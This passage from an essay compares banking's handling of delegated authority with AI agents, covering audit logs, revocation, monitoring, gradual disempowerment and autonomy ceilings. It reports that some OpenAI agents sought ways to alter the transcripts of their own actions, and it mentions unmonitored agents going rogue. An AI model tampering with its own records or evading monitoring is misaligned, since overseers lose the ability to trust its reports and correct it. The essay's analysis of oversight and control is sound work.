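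But someone has to keep the records and look at them in time. Anthropic did not find one of the four incidents, which happened in January 2026, until August. An earlier, narrower search had missed it. Only 20 per cent of the software developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did. The agents must also be unable to alter the records. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions, with limited success. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues call for logs that reveal tampering and a record of which version of each policy was in force.

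Revoking authority can also be faster with AI agents than it was when banks did it by circular. A company can withdraw an agent's access from every copy at once, within seconds, and the agent has no union, lawyer or board allies to contest the decision. However, actions approved before the withdrawal may still be waiting to take effect. In an example from Shajari, a trading agent gets approval for an order, but its limit falls while the order is in a queue. A system that checks permission only at the time of approval will still execute the order. Shajari's design numbers each state of the agent's authority and rejects any order that carries an old number.

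Being able to stop a system quickly doesn't help if nobody knows it needs to be stopped. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored". Barings, too, could have stopped Leeson at any time but didn't know it needed to.

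### Steps that add up

Even if each promotion is reasonable, the promotions may add up to a level of authority that nobody would have chosen to grant. Better tests would not answer this objection to granting authority in stages.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of this work, people lose the leverage that came from being needed. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to voters. These pressures can reinforce one another, since firms that hand over more decisions to AI gain an advantage and may use their money to loosen the rules for everyone. This can happen without any AI system misbehaving, and by the time people object, they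 may no longer be able to reverse it.

The history of Claude Code is a small example of how such steps accumulate. In February 2026 its default settings required the user to approve each action, though many users had turned this off. In August Anthropic made automatic review the default for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic had good evidence for the decision, because its testers had caught so few dangerous commands, and people had already given up much of this control in practice. Users can still switch back, but no one ever decided how much of the world's programming should run without human approval.

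Kulveit and colleagues are making an argument about the future rather than reporting a measurement, and authority granted in stages can have a limit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it becomes. In Shajari's design, good evidence can restore or widen an agent's authority only up to a limit that the principal has set. American nuclear policy also sets a limit, since no officer can earn the authority to order a launch through a good record.

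A ceiling lasts only as long as the people who can raise it want to keep it. The Medici bank dropped its ban on lending to rulers when the ban became inconvenient, and Citigroup loosened a limit during the pandemic and forgot to tighten it again. A ceiling is safer if the people who profit from more automation cannot raise it, and if any exception expires on a fixed date.

Banks also need to practice revoking authority. A bank that has used agents for five years may be legally free to switch them off but have nobody left who can judge a loan. It could test whether it can still take back its authority by making its lending staff work without the agents for a few days each quarter, as traders must spend two weeks away from their desks. This would slow lending somewhat. But if the bank's competitors automate fully and undercut it, it may have to follow them or close, and only a rule that binds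 the whole industry would help.

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much authority AI should ever have. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsweek that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Axios stood by its report.

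All three companies sell agents that take over decisions, and each benefits from appearing more responsible than the others, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will do. Amodei's distinction between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car, is more useful. It would permit a refund agent and forbid an AI legislature, and most people would probably agree with both. It is less helpful for an agent that decides who gets a mortgage, a hospital bed or a visa, because each of those decisions is a task, yet a society that delegated all of them would hand over much of its government.
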